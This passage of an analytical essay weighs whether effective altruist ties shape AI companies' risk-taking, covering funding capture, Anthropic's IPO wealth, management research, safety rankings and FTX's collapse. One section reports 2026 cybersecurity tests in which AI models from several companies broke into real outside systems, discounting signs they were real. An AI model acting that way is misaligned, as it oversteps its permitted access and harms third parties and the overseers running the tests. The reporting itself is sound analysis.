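This kind of capture could happen through donations and jobs, without bribery. Some effective altruists who work at AI companies have become rich from their shares, and they want to donate to causes the movement recommends, including nonprofits that test AI models. People also move from the movement's organizations to AI companies, as Karnofsky and Carlsmith did when they left its main grantmaker for Anthropic. A nonprofit that campaigned to shut Anthropic down would threaten the fortunes of possible donors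 and perhaps its own staff's future jobs.

After his article on the trustees, Davis made a related charge in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). By his count, based on a public database of EA grants, nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants went to long-term and existential risk, and about $150 million went to global health. Much of the AI money pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships for people already in the movement. He adds that research meant to make AI safe, such as training models on human feedback, has also helped AI companies by making their models more capable.

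Davis also argues that effective altruists should no longer consider AI safety neglected, because investors value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. He confuses money for building AI with money for restraining it. Coefficient Giving's $490 million is about 0.6% of the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its share offering. The comparison does support his larger point, because a field that small could easily come to depend on one company's shareholders.

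### The fortunes from Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by AsiaOne, values the seven founders' 80% pledge at $112 billion. That implies total holdings of about $140 billion. If their stakes are equal, each founder has about $20 billion and would keep about $4 billion after fulfilling the pledge. At least four of the seven have a documented EA tie, though some of these ties are only a pledge or a marriage.

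The company also matches employees' gifts of stock and has promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports TechCrunch's combined estimate for the fund, the employees' pledges and the matches. The founders' pledge must be largely separate, because it is far bigger than the estimate for employees. For comparison, Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* puts the 2025 grants of six EA-aligned grantmakers at $1.25 billion.

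| Money | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Promise, valued at the offering price |
| Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | Company commitment; TechCrunch's estimate of its value |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | TechCrunch's estimate |
| Company matches | $53 billion | TechCrunch's estimate |
| Coefficient Giving, since 2014 | Over $8 billion | Grants |
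| Six EA-aligned grantmakers, 2025 | $1.25 billion | Grants |

(Older counts of Coefficient Giving's total are about half as large.)

None of the money in TechCrunch's estimate had reached a charity when Faisal wrote, two days after the listing. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The shares' value also changes quickly. Anthropic priced them at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day and fell 13% on the second. That fall cut the value of the founders' pledge by about $17 billion, twice the total Coefficient Giving has granted since 2014. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

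Not all of this money should be counted as effective altruist, either. One founder plans to donate to the Trump administration's savings accounts for children, and the movement itself recommends malaria nets as well as AI research. Shultz cites reports that employees talk more about where to donate their stock than about anything else related to the listing, and that some favor EA organizations. Even a small share would greatly increase funding for AI safety. If 5% of the estimated $76 billion in employee pledges and matches went to the field, it would receive $3.8 billion, nearly eight times the amount that Davis counts as going to long-term risk in Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants.

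### Can shareholders pay for their own critics?

Defenders of the movement reply that a funder can own part of a company and still support people who attack it. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The transfer removes their personal financial incentive, but the nonprofit still has more to give away when the shares rise, and the couple have not named the nonprofit.

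Some watchdogs refuse money that could compromise their independence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down other donations to stay impartial. Epoch AI, a research group, accepts money from large AI companies. The listing has not silenced everyone in AI safety. The Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees, yet it organized the statement against Anthropic that came out the day before the listing. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates.

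Less visible effects are harder to rule out. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal proves little, because a funder that thought her strategy was bad would also have refused. Coefficient Giving has admitted that it holds too large a share of the field's funding and has asked other donors to correct its "blind spots", though donors who work at Anthropic may not be well placed to do so.

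In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Hauser (2026) judges how sincerely people fear a danger by what they will sacrifice to avert it. Cancer patients accept chemotherapy even though it harms the rest of the body, and Russia burned its own crops to starve Napoleon's army. If safety advocates and their EA funders really fear extinction, he argues, they should accept policies they would otherwise dislike. This is a reasonable demand, but a person can believe there is an emergency and still doubt that a particular sacrifice would help.

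### Do weak checks make beliefs more important?

Founders' beliefs seem to matter more if a few of them can do what they like. In an invented example, a reckless chief executive has a 10% chance of ordering something disastrous and a careful one has a 5% chance. If outside checks stop nine such orders in ten, the risk is 1% under the reckless executive and 0.5% under the careful one. If they stop only one in ten, the risks are 9% and 4.5%, so the choice of executive matters nine times as much.

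The same numbers also support the structural critics. Under the reckless executive, stronger checks cut the risk by eight points, while switching to the careful executive without those checks cuts it by four and a half. A sufficiently careful leader would cut the risk more than the checks do, but voters have no reliable way to identify one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Leaders' beliefs therefore matter at Anthropic now, and would matter less if someone outside the company could block their decisions.

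It is also unclear who that someone should be. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* asks what standard, if not the law, should decide how the government may use AI. Rob Wiblin (2026) of 80,000 Hours, who has spent years calling for more government oversight of AI, asked himself whether he was a hypocrite for opposing what he called the Pentagon's attempted "corporate murder" of Anthropic. His positions are compatible if oversight means general rules that a court can review, rather than an official's power to punish one company. Effective altruists have also written about concentrated power. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, an October 2025 post, urged the movement to work on that and other neglected problems, and judged this generally more valuable than adding to existing safety work.

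### A company whose leaders have no EA ties

If the structural critics are right, a company without EA ties is as dangerous as Anthropic whenever its leaders have as much control. Google's military work fits this fairly well. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, which brought AI into military intelligence analysis. In 2025 it dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons. Voters approved neither decision. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists Anthropic among the companies that continued the Maven work. If EA ties made a company hostile to the military, Google would have been more likely than Anthropic to continue it.

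The structural argument is less useful for explaining why companies with similar power behave differently. In spring 2026, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Google and OpenAI agreed to put their models on classified networks. OpenAI says that, like Anthropic, it rules out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

If the capture argument is right, a company without EA ties would face harsher critics, because its employees would not be funding them. Safety nonprofits would criticize Anthropic less harshly than xAI or Meta for the same conduct. A company without those ties could still seek influence over Congress and the Pentagon, as the contractors in Yeung's investigation do. Anthropic also seeks political influence, and gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who support AI safety rules. A researcher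 could test for capture by choosing one practice, such as releasing a model before outside evaluators have finished, and comparing what the same nonprofits wrote about it at each company before and after Anthropic's employees began donating.

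## Whether a leader's beliefs change the risks a company takes

All the arguments so far depend on how much one leader can change a company. Management researchers have studied that question for four decades, mostly at large, publicly traded American companies.

Many researchers who study this question start from upper echelons theory, which Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed in 1984. According to *Upper Echelons Theory*, a book chapter on the idea, top executives view their situations through "their own highly personalized lenses", which are shaped by their experience, values and personality. For example, two chief executives might read the same test report on a new AI model. One, who has spent years thinking about existential risk, might treat an odd result as a warning, while the other might assume it is a bug. The theory makes this difference plausible, but it doesn't predict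 how large it will be or whether a particular belief will lead an executive to take more or less risk.

### What studies of executives have found

Researchers can rarely ask chief executives what they believe, so they rely on public evidence. Political donations are some of the best evidence, because American campaigns must disclose those of more than $200. In *A conservative contradiction?*, Hudson (2025) studied 375 firms between 2000 and 2022, using ten years of donations to score each chief executive from 0 (all to Democrats) to 1 (all to Republicans). Hudson measured risk by subtracting a firm's advertising spending from its research spending, dividing by its assets and putting the result on a 100-point scale. The measure treats research as riskier because it may come to nothing, while advertising sells existing products.

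Psychologists have found conservatives warier of uncertainty, so Hudson expected them to run more cautious firms. On average they scored just 0.57 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39). A clearer effect appeared only when Hudson took account of how much politicians in Washington were fighting each other, as measured by an index of newspaper coverage:

effect of a fully Republican donor = −5.54 + 0.039 × conflict index

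When political conflict was low (an index of 91), the effect was about −2 points, or slightly more caution. When conflict was high (162), the effect was about +0.8, or slightly less caution. Hudson's explanation is that gridlock keeps laws stable, which makes conservatives more comfortable with long-term bets. Both effects are small compared with the variation between firms, which has a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Ideology and political conflict together explained only 1.7% of that variation.

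Earlier work found a more consistent link. *Corporate Policies of Republican Managers* (Hutton, Jiang and Kumar, 2014) matched 49,722 donations to 5,183 senior managers between 1992 and 2008. Firms with Republican managers borrowed less, invested less and chose safer projects. Their chief executives also cut investment more sharply than others after the September 11 attacks and the collapse of Lehman Brothers. But newer research doesn't fully support these findings. *CEO Political Ideology, Shareholder Primacy and Payout Policy* (2025) covers S&P 500 chief executives from 1997 to 2019 and reports that conservatives pay more to shareholders. The journal version, *CEO political ideology and payout policy* (2025), reports no effect on research spending or capital investment.

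Religion may be a closer comparison because, like effective altruism, it combines a moral doctrine with a community and often a duty to give. Baxamusa and Jalal (2012), in *CEO's Religious Affiliation and Managerial Conservatism*, found that firms with Catholic chief executives had about 3.91% less debt relative to their size than firms with Protestant ones, and spent 1.26% less on research. The Catholic executives also played less risky sports. These differences are modest, and a person's denomination is a weak indicator of how seriously they take its teachings.

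*Military CEOs* (Benmelech and Frydman, 2014) covers 4,013 chief executives at 2,402 firms between 1980 and 2006. Firms run by veterans invested less and borrowed slightly less than others. The largest effect was on fraud, with military service associated with a 70% lower likelihood of it. These findings differ from what one might expect from psychological research, which had linked military service to aggression, overconfidence and risk-taking. It is hard to predict from a person's background alone how it will influence them. The influence of effective altruism is at least as hard to predict, because the argument for risk neutrality favors taking more risk, while the fear of catastrophe favors taking less.

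Honest and cautious people may simply be more likely to enlist. Benmelech and Frydman tested this using year of birth, since men of some ages were much more likely to be drafted. The test supported their results on investment, research spending and performance in downturns, but they don't list fraud among the findings it confirmed.

Traits and experiences that have little to do with a person's ethics can also affect the risks a company takes. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate (2008), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, classed chief executives as overconfident if they held on to their stock options long after a cautious person would have cashed them in. These executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition. *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (2020) links managers who started work during a recession to shares that move less with the market. Their effect on beta, which is 1 for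 a share that moves exactly with the market, was 0.24 lower than other managers'. An executive's temperament or early career could therefore explain a choice that outsiders blame on ethical beliefs.

All these studies deal with ordinary business risk, and their measures can mislead when applied to AI. On Hudson's scale, an AI company that hired hundreds of safety researchers would look riskier, because their salaries count as research spending.

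### Boards choose leaders who fit

Even a strong link between belief and behavior may not mean that one causes the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 cautious firms borrow 20% of their assets and 100 fast-growing firms borrow 40%, whoever runs them. The cautious firms like religious chief executives and hire them 70% of the time, while the growing firms do so 30% of the time. The average debt is then:

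- under religious chief executives: 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 26%
- under the others: 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 40 = 34%

A researcher would find a gap of eight percentage points even though no chief executive had changed anything.

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tried to separate managers' influence from that of their firms by following about 500 top managers who moved between some 600 firms. They predicted each firm's behavior from the firm, the year and business conditions, and found that a manager's two employers tended to depart from the prediction in the same direction. A manager whose first firm had 1% more debt than predicted typically had about 0.5% more at the second. The gap between managers at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the debt ranking was 0.16, at firms where debt averaged 0.34 of assets. That suggests a large personal effect, but adding the managers' identities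 to the model raised the share of variation in debt that it explained only from 39% to 41%. Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured cause and effect, because firms do not hire top executives at random.

Later work has cast doubt on even this. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) repeated the analysis in *Revisiting managerial “style”* and mostly got weaker results. They then randomly reassigned managers in the data to firms where those managers had never worked. The fake careers produced effects about as strong as the real ones. Much of the apparent influence of individual managers may therefore come from the statistical method.

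A better test looks at chief executives who leave for reasons unrelated to company policy, such as death or illness. An early version of such a study, *Managers Who Lack Style* (Small, 2011), covered 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007 and found no abnormal changes in growth, investment, debt or profitability after these departures. The published version, *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013), found unusually large changes after other departures, especially when the board probably had many candidates to choose from. The researchers think boards that want a new policy look for a leader whose style suits it. On this view, leaders do influence companies, but mostly in directions the board already wanted.

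The finding about deaths could also reflect how boards choose successors. A board that was happy with the old policy will probably appoint someone similar, so policy stays the same even if the leader's style matters. A better test would look at successors with different beliefs. Hutton and colleagues found that debt fell when a more conservative chief executive took over. It also fell when the change followed a death, but they had too few deaths for a reliable result.

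Most AI founders were not appointed by a board. The Amodeis and their colleagues built Anthropic around their worries about AI, then attracted employees and investors who shared them. The company's caution and its leaders' beliefs could therefore come from the same source, and replacing one person might change little. Hudson's *Selection or Socialization* (2025) found that senior executives gradually moved toward their chief executive's politics while working together, with only weak evidence that chief executives had picked people who already agreed with them. If beliefs about AI spread the same way, a founder could shape a whole leadership team without hiring for ideology.

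Founders may also have more influence than the executives in these studies, most of whom answered to boards that could fire them. Bertrand and Schoar expected a manager's personal style to matter more at companies with weak controls. So a founder who controls the votes probably has a larger effect than the small ones found at ordinary listed firms, though nobody knows how much larger.

### What psychologists have measured about effective altruists

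Psychologists have measured some of the values behind effective altruism but seem to have done little research on its members' willingness to take risks.

*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues, 2018) introduced a questionnaire that separates two parts of utilitarian thinking: impartial concern for everyone's well-being, and willingness to harm some people to help a greater number. Among the general public, the two were independent. People with more impartial concern tended to show more empathy, while people more willing to cause harm scored higher on psychopathic traits. This counts against the idea that anyone who cares equally about strangers is ready to break rules for them. It is less reassuring about committed utilitarians, because accepting the whole theory gives them a reason to accept both parts.

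In *What Psychological Traits Predict Interest in Effective Altruism?* (2022), Lucius Caviola and colleagues identified two traits among people drawn to the movement: a wide circle of moral concern and a strong preference for effective ways of helping. Neither trait is a measure of risk appetite. A donor with both might choose a dependable charity, as Dario Amodei did in 2010, or a high-risk one.

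The community survey mainly shows who the members are and which causes they favor. No published study appears to have tested whether effective altruists break rules more often than similar people, and none appears to cover executives with EA ties. A survey of ordinary members could not fill that gap. People who found companies have already accepted a high chance of failure, whatever their philosophy, so founders with EA ties should be compared with other founders.

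### How the AI companies compare

Without a study of executives, the nearest thing to a test is to compare companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and survey responses from five of the companies. Grades range from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points).

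| Company | Score | Overall | Existential safety | Current harms | Documented EA ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B− | Some founders, senior staff and trustees |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | C | Former directors; some staff |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | C | Some staff |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | D− | None known among leaders |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F | None known among leaders |

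The other four companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) scored between 0.33 and 0.88. Anthropic came first overall, as it had in the previous edition, and led five of the six areas. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers.

Defenders of leaders with EA ties would predict this order, but the sizes of the gaps support their case less. Anthropic scored 0.38 points higher than OpenAI, while OpenAI scored 1.63 points higher than xAI, and EA has no strong influence on the current leaders of OpenAI or xAI. Something else must explain most of the spread. The rankings also changed faster than leaders' beliefs are likely to. Between the winter and summer editions, xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth, though Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg remained in charge.

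Musk is also hard to classify. In 2022 he called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", and he has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. But the panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company. If sympathy for longtermism counted as a tie to effective altruism, the company with the strongest ties would rank first, but Musk's company would also have ties and would rank close to last.

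The index may also favor Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for publishing their rules, answering its survey, supporting outside safety research and endorsing a public statement on superintelligence. Leaders who share the concerns of the AI safety community will do more of these things, so the grades partly measure agreement with that community. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the institute and was an early investor in Anthropic. But the experts who graded the companies do not work for the institute, and they gave no company better than a D+ for existential safety. Anthropic also led on current harms, where the indicators include user privacy and standard safety benchmarks, so shared priorities can't explain its whole lead.

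Leaders with and without EA ties seem to have responded to the same competition in the same way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, the promise that matters most to the case for careful leaders. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

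### The 2026 testing incidents

The experts considered evidence only up to June 3, 2026, so their grades do not reflect incidents that companies disclosed that summer. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. British government testers reported a separate case.

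Other companies had the same problem. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Anthropic's leaders were concerned about catastrophe, but that did not prevent a failure that also happened at companies whose leaders have no known EA ties.

Outsiders can't use these reports to rank the companies, because they don't know how many tests each one ran. Four incidents in 1,000 tests is a lower rate than one in 100. A company will also report more incidents if it tests more, searches its records more thoroughly or publishes more of what it finds. Anthropic's four disclosures could therefore reflect poor control of its tests, unusual openness, or both.

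The incidents are also weak evidence about leaders' appetite for risk. Executives decide how much danger to accept, but engineers set up the test networks, so a cautious leader can still run a company that makes careless mistakes. Better evidence would be whether anyone had warned the executives that a test might reach real systems, and whether they went ahead anyway.

### What data could settle the question

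The index covers nine companies, and only Anthropic has strong, current EA ties among its founders. If such ties had no effect, Anthropic would still have a one-in-nine chance of ranking first. Researchers usually want a result that would arise by chance less than one time in 20, which a single ranking of nine companies cannot provide. Further editions add little, because they grade the same companies under mostly the same leaders.

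Counting serious incidents would take even longer. Suppose companies without EA ties have a 20% chance of a serious incident each year, and careful leaders with ties cut this to 10%. Researchers would need about 200 company-years of data from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Anthropic has existed for about five years. Researchers would probably need even more data than this, since one year at a company is a lot like the next.

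Better incident reports would still help, but they would need to cover every frontier company, use the same definition of an incident, and count tests and near misses as well as accidents. The US government has taken a first step. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, which first met in October, assigned Emil Michael to establish ways to report incidents. Michael has publicly attacked the ideology behind AI safety, so researchers would trust the data more if the rules left him little discretion over which companies' incidents to count.

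Researchers could learn more about the effects of EA ties by looking beyond AI, since founders in many industries have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. A study could match these founders with others of the same age, industry and funding, then compare the two groups' debts, business failures and legal penalties. Some of the difference might come from the kind of person who signs a pledge. Comparing each founder's decisions before and after signing would reduce that problem, though a founder may adopt the movement's ideas years before signing.

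For AI companies, records of individual decisions would be more useful than totals. An outside reviewer could collect every case in which safety staff asked for a delay, then record how strong the evidence was, what the company would have lost by waiting and what the chief executive did. Companies make many such decisions each year, so a pattern might appear long before a catastrophe. The most informative cases would come just after a chief executive died or left because of illness and was replaced by someone with different beliefs, because the staff, models and competitors would still be the same.

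## What the collapse of FTX shows

FTX left its customers about $8 billion short when it collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The trial and bankruptcy produced an unusually detailed record of his decisions, which helps in judging how much his philosophy explains them, though one case cannot show how founders with EA ties usually behave.

### How customers' money reached Alameda

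FTX promised to keep customers' deposits safe while they traded cryptocurrencies. Its largest customer was Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried founded in 2017 and controlled. Alameda was also FTX's main market maker, meaning it constantly offered to buy and sell so that others could trade. Exchanges often give market makers some credit, but Alameda's arrangement went much further, according to the June 2026 appeals court opinion in *United States of America v. Samuel Bankman-Fried*, published by FindLaw.

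Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had built "special privileges" for Alameda into the exchange's code. Alameda could run a negative balance and draw on a $65 billion line of credit. FTX automatically sold the holdings of other customers whose accounts ran too low, but it exempted Alameda. Some customers who thought they were sending dollars to FTX were paying into Alameda's bank account.

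Alameda used customers' money to cover its own losses, invest in other companies, buy property and make political donations. The size of its debt was hard to see even inside FTX. Molly White, who writes a crypto industry newsletter, describes an account in the name of an outside customer who apparently never controlled it. Wang testified that staff moved Alameda's negative balance into that account, which excluded it from the calculation of the interest Alameda owed.

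Crypto prices fell sharply in 2022. Alameda's assets had exceeded its debts by more than $40 billion in late 2021, but by June the margin was about $10 billion, and its lenders began to recall their loans. Caroline Ellison, then Alameda's chief executive, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' money and to send one lender a false balance sheet.

On November 2 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Much of Alameda's wealth turned out to be in FTT, a token that FTX had created, and Alameda could not sell much of it without crashing the price. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

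| Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $65 billion | Limit on Alameda's credit at FTX |
| $13 billion | Alameda's borrowing from FTX, in the testimony of engineering head Nishad Singh |
| $8.7 billion | FTX's debt to its customers, in the bankruptcy team's June 2023 report |
| $8 billion | Customers' losses, as the judge found at sentencing |

Early press reports, such as one in Malay Mail (2022), put the customer money used to prop up Alameda at $10 billion. Figures differ partly because they describe different dates and partly because FTX had not kept reliable accounts.

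Bankman-Fried still maintains that FTX was solvent and merely short of cash. Customers did eventually recover more than expected. Under a plan that a judge approved in October 2024, most were due about 119% of the value of their holdings at November 2022 prices. Bitcoin's price had almost quadrupled by then, so a customer who had deposited one bitcoin was due enough to buy roughly a third of one.

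### What John Ray found

John Ray, who replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive, had overseen the bankruptcy of the energy company Enron. He told the court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls", according to Axios' *Bankrupt FTX’s new chief describes “unprecedented” failure of corporate controls* (2022). His team sorted more than 130 related companies into four groups for the bankruptcy, according to Protos' *FTX bankruptcy*. Ray said that many of the companies had never held a board meeting.

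Ray's declaration listed basic failures. FTX had no complete record of its bank accounts or employees. Staff asked for payments in an online chat, and supervisors approved them with emojis. Bankman-Fried and Wang controlled the group's digital assets. Unchained reports that executives used a group email account, and Ray said it was unsecured and that they used it to reach the secret keys to those assets. Anyone who got into the account might have been able to take billions of dollars.

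A longer report from Ray's team in April 2023 said the group did much of its accounting in QuickBooks, software meant for small businesses. Bankman-Fried had joked to colleagues that Alameda was far beyond the point where an auditor could finish an audit. The lack of separation between the companies also made personal spending easy. Ray's team counted $3.2 billion in payments and loans, mostly from Alameda, to six insiders, including $2.2 billion to Bankman-Fried.

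The estate was paying Ray's team to investigate its former managers, so a court-appointed examiner, the former federal prosecutor Robert Cleary, reviewed the work independently. In his May 2024 report, Cleary agreed with the team's broad conclusions. He also wrote that FTX had paid about $25 million to settle with seven whistleblowers. Some of them had raised concerns about the group's relationship with Alameda or its compliance with the law, but they had no independent board to report to.

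At trial, Bankman-Fried testified that his biggest mistake was having no risk management team and no chief risk officer. But an oversight cannot explain why FTX's software exempted a single customer from the exchange's rules.

### Trial evidence on his attitude to risk

Ellison gave the most direct evidence that Bankman-Fried's philosophy affected how he ran the business. She testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought rules against lying and stealing did not fit that framework. He had told her he would toss a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it more than twice as good, which is nearly the bet he had accepted from Cowen.

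She also described a real decision of the same kind. In late 2021 Bankman-Fried asked her to study the effect of another $3 billion in venture investments. She concluded that if markets fell and lenders recalled their loans, Alameda could not repay them without using FTX customers' money. He went ahead, and within a year markets had fallen and the lenders had asked for their money back.

Ellison had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to blame Bankman-Fried. Her account of his appetite for risk is still easy to believe, because he had said much the same in public before anyone accused him of a crime. Her testimony that working under him had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal" is harder to check. It is evidence of how he influenced her, but it doesn't show whether philosophy or ordinary pressure from a boss was responsible.

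Other witnesses described conduct that can be explained without philosophy. Singh testified that Bankman-Fried told him to backdate and falsify revenue figures. Can Sun, FTX's general counsel, said Bankman-Fried had asked him for legal justifications for the missing money and was "not surprised at all" to hear that the facts supported none of them. The deception shows that Bankman-Fried knew customers had not agreed to the risk, though even if he sincerely believed the transfers were right, he had a reason to hide them, because customers would have left.

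### Conviction, appeals and a pardon request

In November 2023 a jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in March 2024 and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Kaplan found that customers had lost $8 billion, FTX's investors $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion. According to CNN (2026), he saw a real risk that Bankman-Fried would be "in a position to do something very bad in the future".

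On June 12, 2026, three appeals judges unanimously upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction. He had argued that Kaplan should have let him show that FTX's investments would have covered everyone's losses. White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* explains that this argument failed because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2025 that a person who gets money by lying about something important commits fraud even without intending anyone to lose money. The appeals judges held that Bankman-Fried defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however sure he was that he could return it.

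In September, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026), which quotes CNN, reports that he is also challenging the forfeiture as an excessive fine. The Court does not appear to have ruled by early December. He had applied for a presidential pardon in June, but chose the category for people who have completed their sentences. White notes that this kind of pardon would restore rights such as voting but would not get him out of prison early, and that President Trump has sounded reluctant to pardon him.

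### Warnings inside the movement from 2018

Effective altruists had seen Bankman-Fried take unusual risks before FTX existed. He started Alameda largely with people from the movement, including Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. In April 2018 she and about half the staff left. She later said concerns about risk management and business ethics were part of the reason. According to *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's 2023 book about Bankman-Fried, the firm had lost track of about $4 million of the cryptocurrency XRP, and Bankman-Fried wanted to keep trading while others wanted to stop and find it. The money turned up after they left, which helped him dismiss their fears.

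In March 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in *Time* that several of the movement's leaders had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried, beginning in 2018. She named MacAskill, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who later ran FTX's main grantmaking fund. Former colleagues had accused him of lying, keeping poor records, refusing ordinary business controls and having inappropriate relationships with subordinates. None of the people Alter interviewed said they had foreseen a fraud on this scale.

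The leaders could not have been expected to predict from the early complaints that Bankman-Fried would steal customers' deposits at a company that did not yet exist, but they did have reason not to vouch for him. In March 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Elon Musk as a possible partner in buying Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied, in messages that a court later made public. Some of the leaders may have heard only parts of the story, and by then FTX's success made the old complaints look like a quarrel among founders.

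The movement's main inquiry was narrow. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. The charity published a summary rather than the full report. It agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX entities in 2022.

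Leaders could have mishandled warnings about FTX without knowing of the fraud. Rebecca Kagan resigned from the board of Effective Ventures over its response to FTX, and wrote in 2024 that it had left serious mistakes unaddressed. Other members called for an independent investigation of the whole movement, but none on that scale appears to have followed. The movement has good evidence that its main charity was not complicit, but it never published a full account of who had heard what.

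### Belief, ordinary fraud or missing controls

Some of the evidence fits the explanation that EA reasoning led to the collapse, including Bankman-Fried's statements about risk and his $3 billion of investments. He made those investments when Alameda was rich and against his own colleague's analysis, so they are hard to explain as acts of desperation.

Effective altruists were among the first to object to how Sam Bankman-Fried handled risk. The staff who left Alameda in 2018 had much the same moral outlook and wanted better accounting and smaller bets. Ellison and Singh, who also had EA ties, stayed and took part in the crimes. A shared philosophy did not determine what people at Alameda did, although friendship and a common cause may have made it easier for those who stayed to trust Bankman-Fried.

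Little of the money reached good causes. FTX's Future Fund, which Beckstead ran, had committed about $160 million by September 2022, or 2% of what customers lost. Bankman-Fried could reply that he planned to give more later, but he complicated that defense a few days after the bankruptcy. Kelsey Piper of Vox asked him by text whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, and he said yes, though not all of it. He later claimed he had meant corporate public relations, not effective altruism. He may have sincerely wanted to give the money away while also enjoying luxury and the company of celebrities.

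Using deposits to repay lenders in June 2022 looks more like ordinary fraud. Owners of a failing company have little left to lose, so they can gain by gambling with other people's money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an owner gets nothing if the company closes today. If he takes $8 billion from customers, it has a 30% chance of recovering, which would leave him with $10 billion and allow him to repay them. Otherwise all the money disappears. The average results are:

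- for the owner: 0.3 × 10 = a gain of $3 billion
- for the customers: 0.7 × 8 = a loss of $5.6 billion

A selfish owner would take the gamble even though it destroys $2.6 billion on average. A risk-neutral altruist who counts the customers' losses would take it only if he overestimated the odds of winning or believed that his own spending did far more good than theirs. Bankman-Fried may have done both, and his philosophy makes the second more plausible.

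People with no known link to effective altruism have committed very similar frauds. Gerald Cotten, who ran the Canadian crypto exchange QuadrigaCX, opened accounts under false names, credited them with money that did not exist and traded against his own customers. The Ontario Securities Commission concluded in 2020 that customers had lost at least C$169 million. Alex Mashinsky, whose crypto lender Celsius owed customers about $4.7 billion when it failed, is serving 12 years for fraud. These cases show that such a fraud can happen without the movement's ideas, but not whether those ideas made it more likely at FTX, since there is no group of crypto exchanges with effective altruist founders to compare with the rest.

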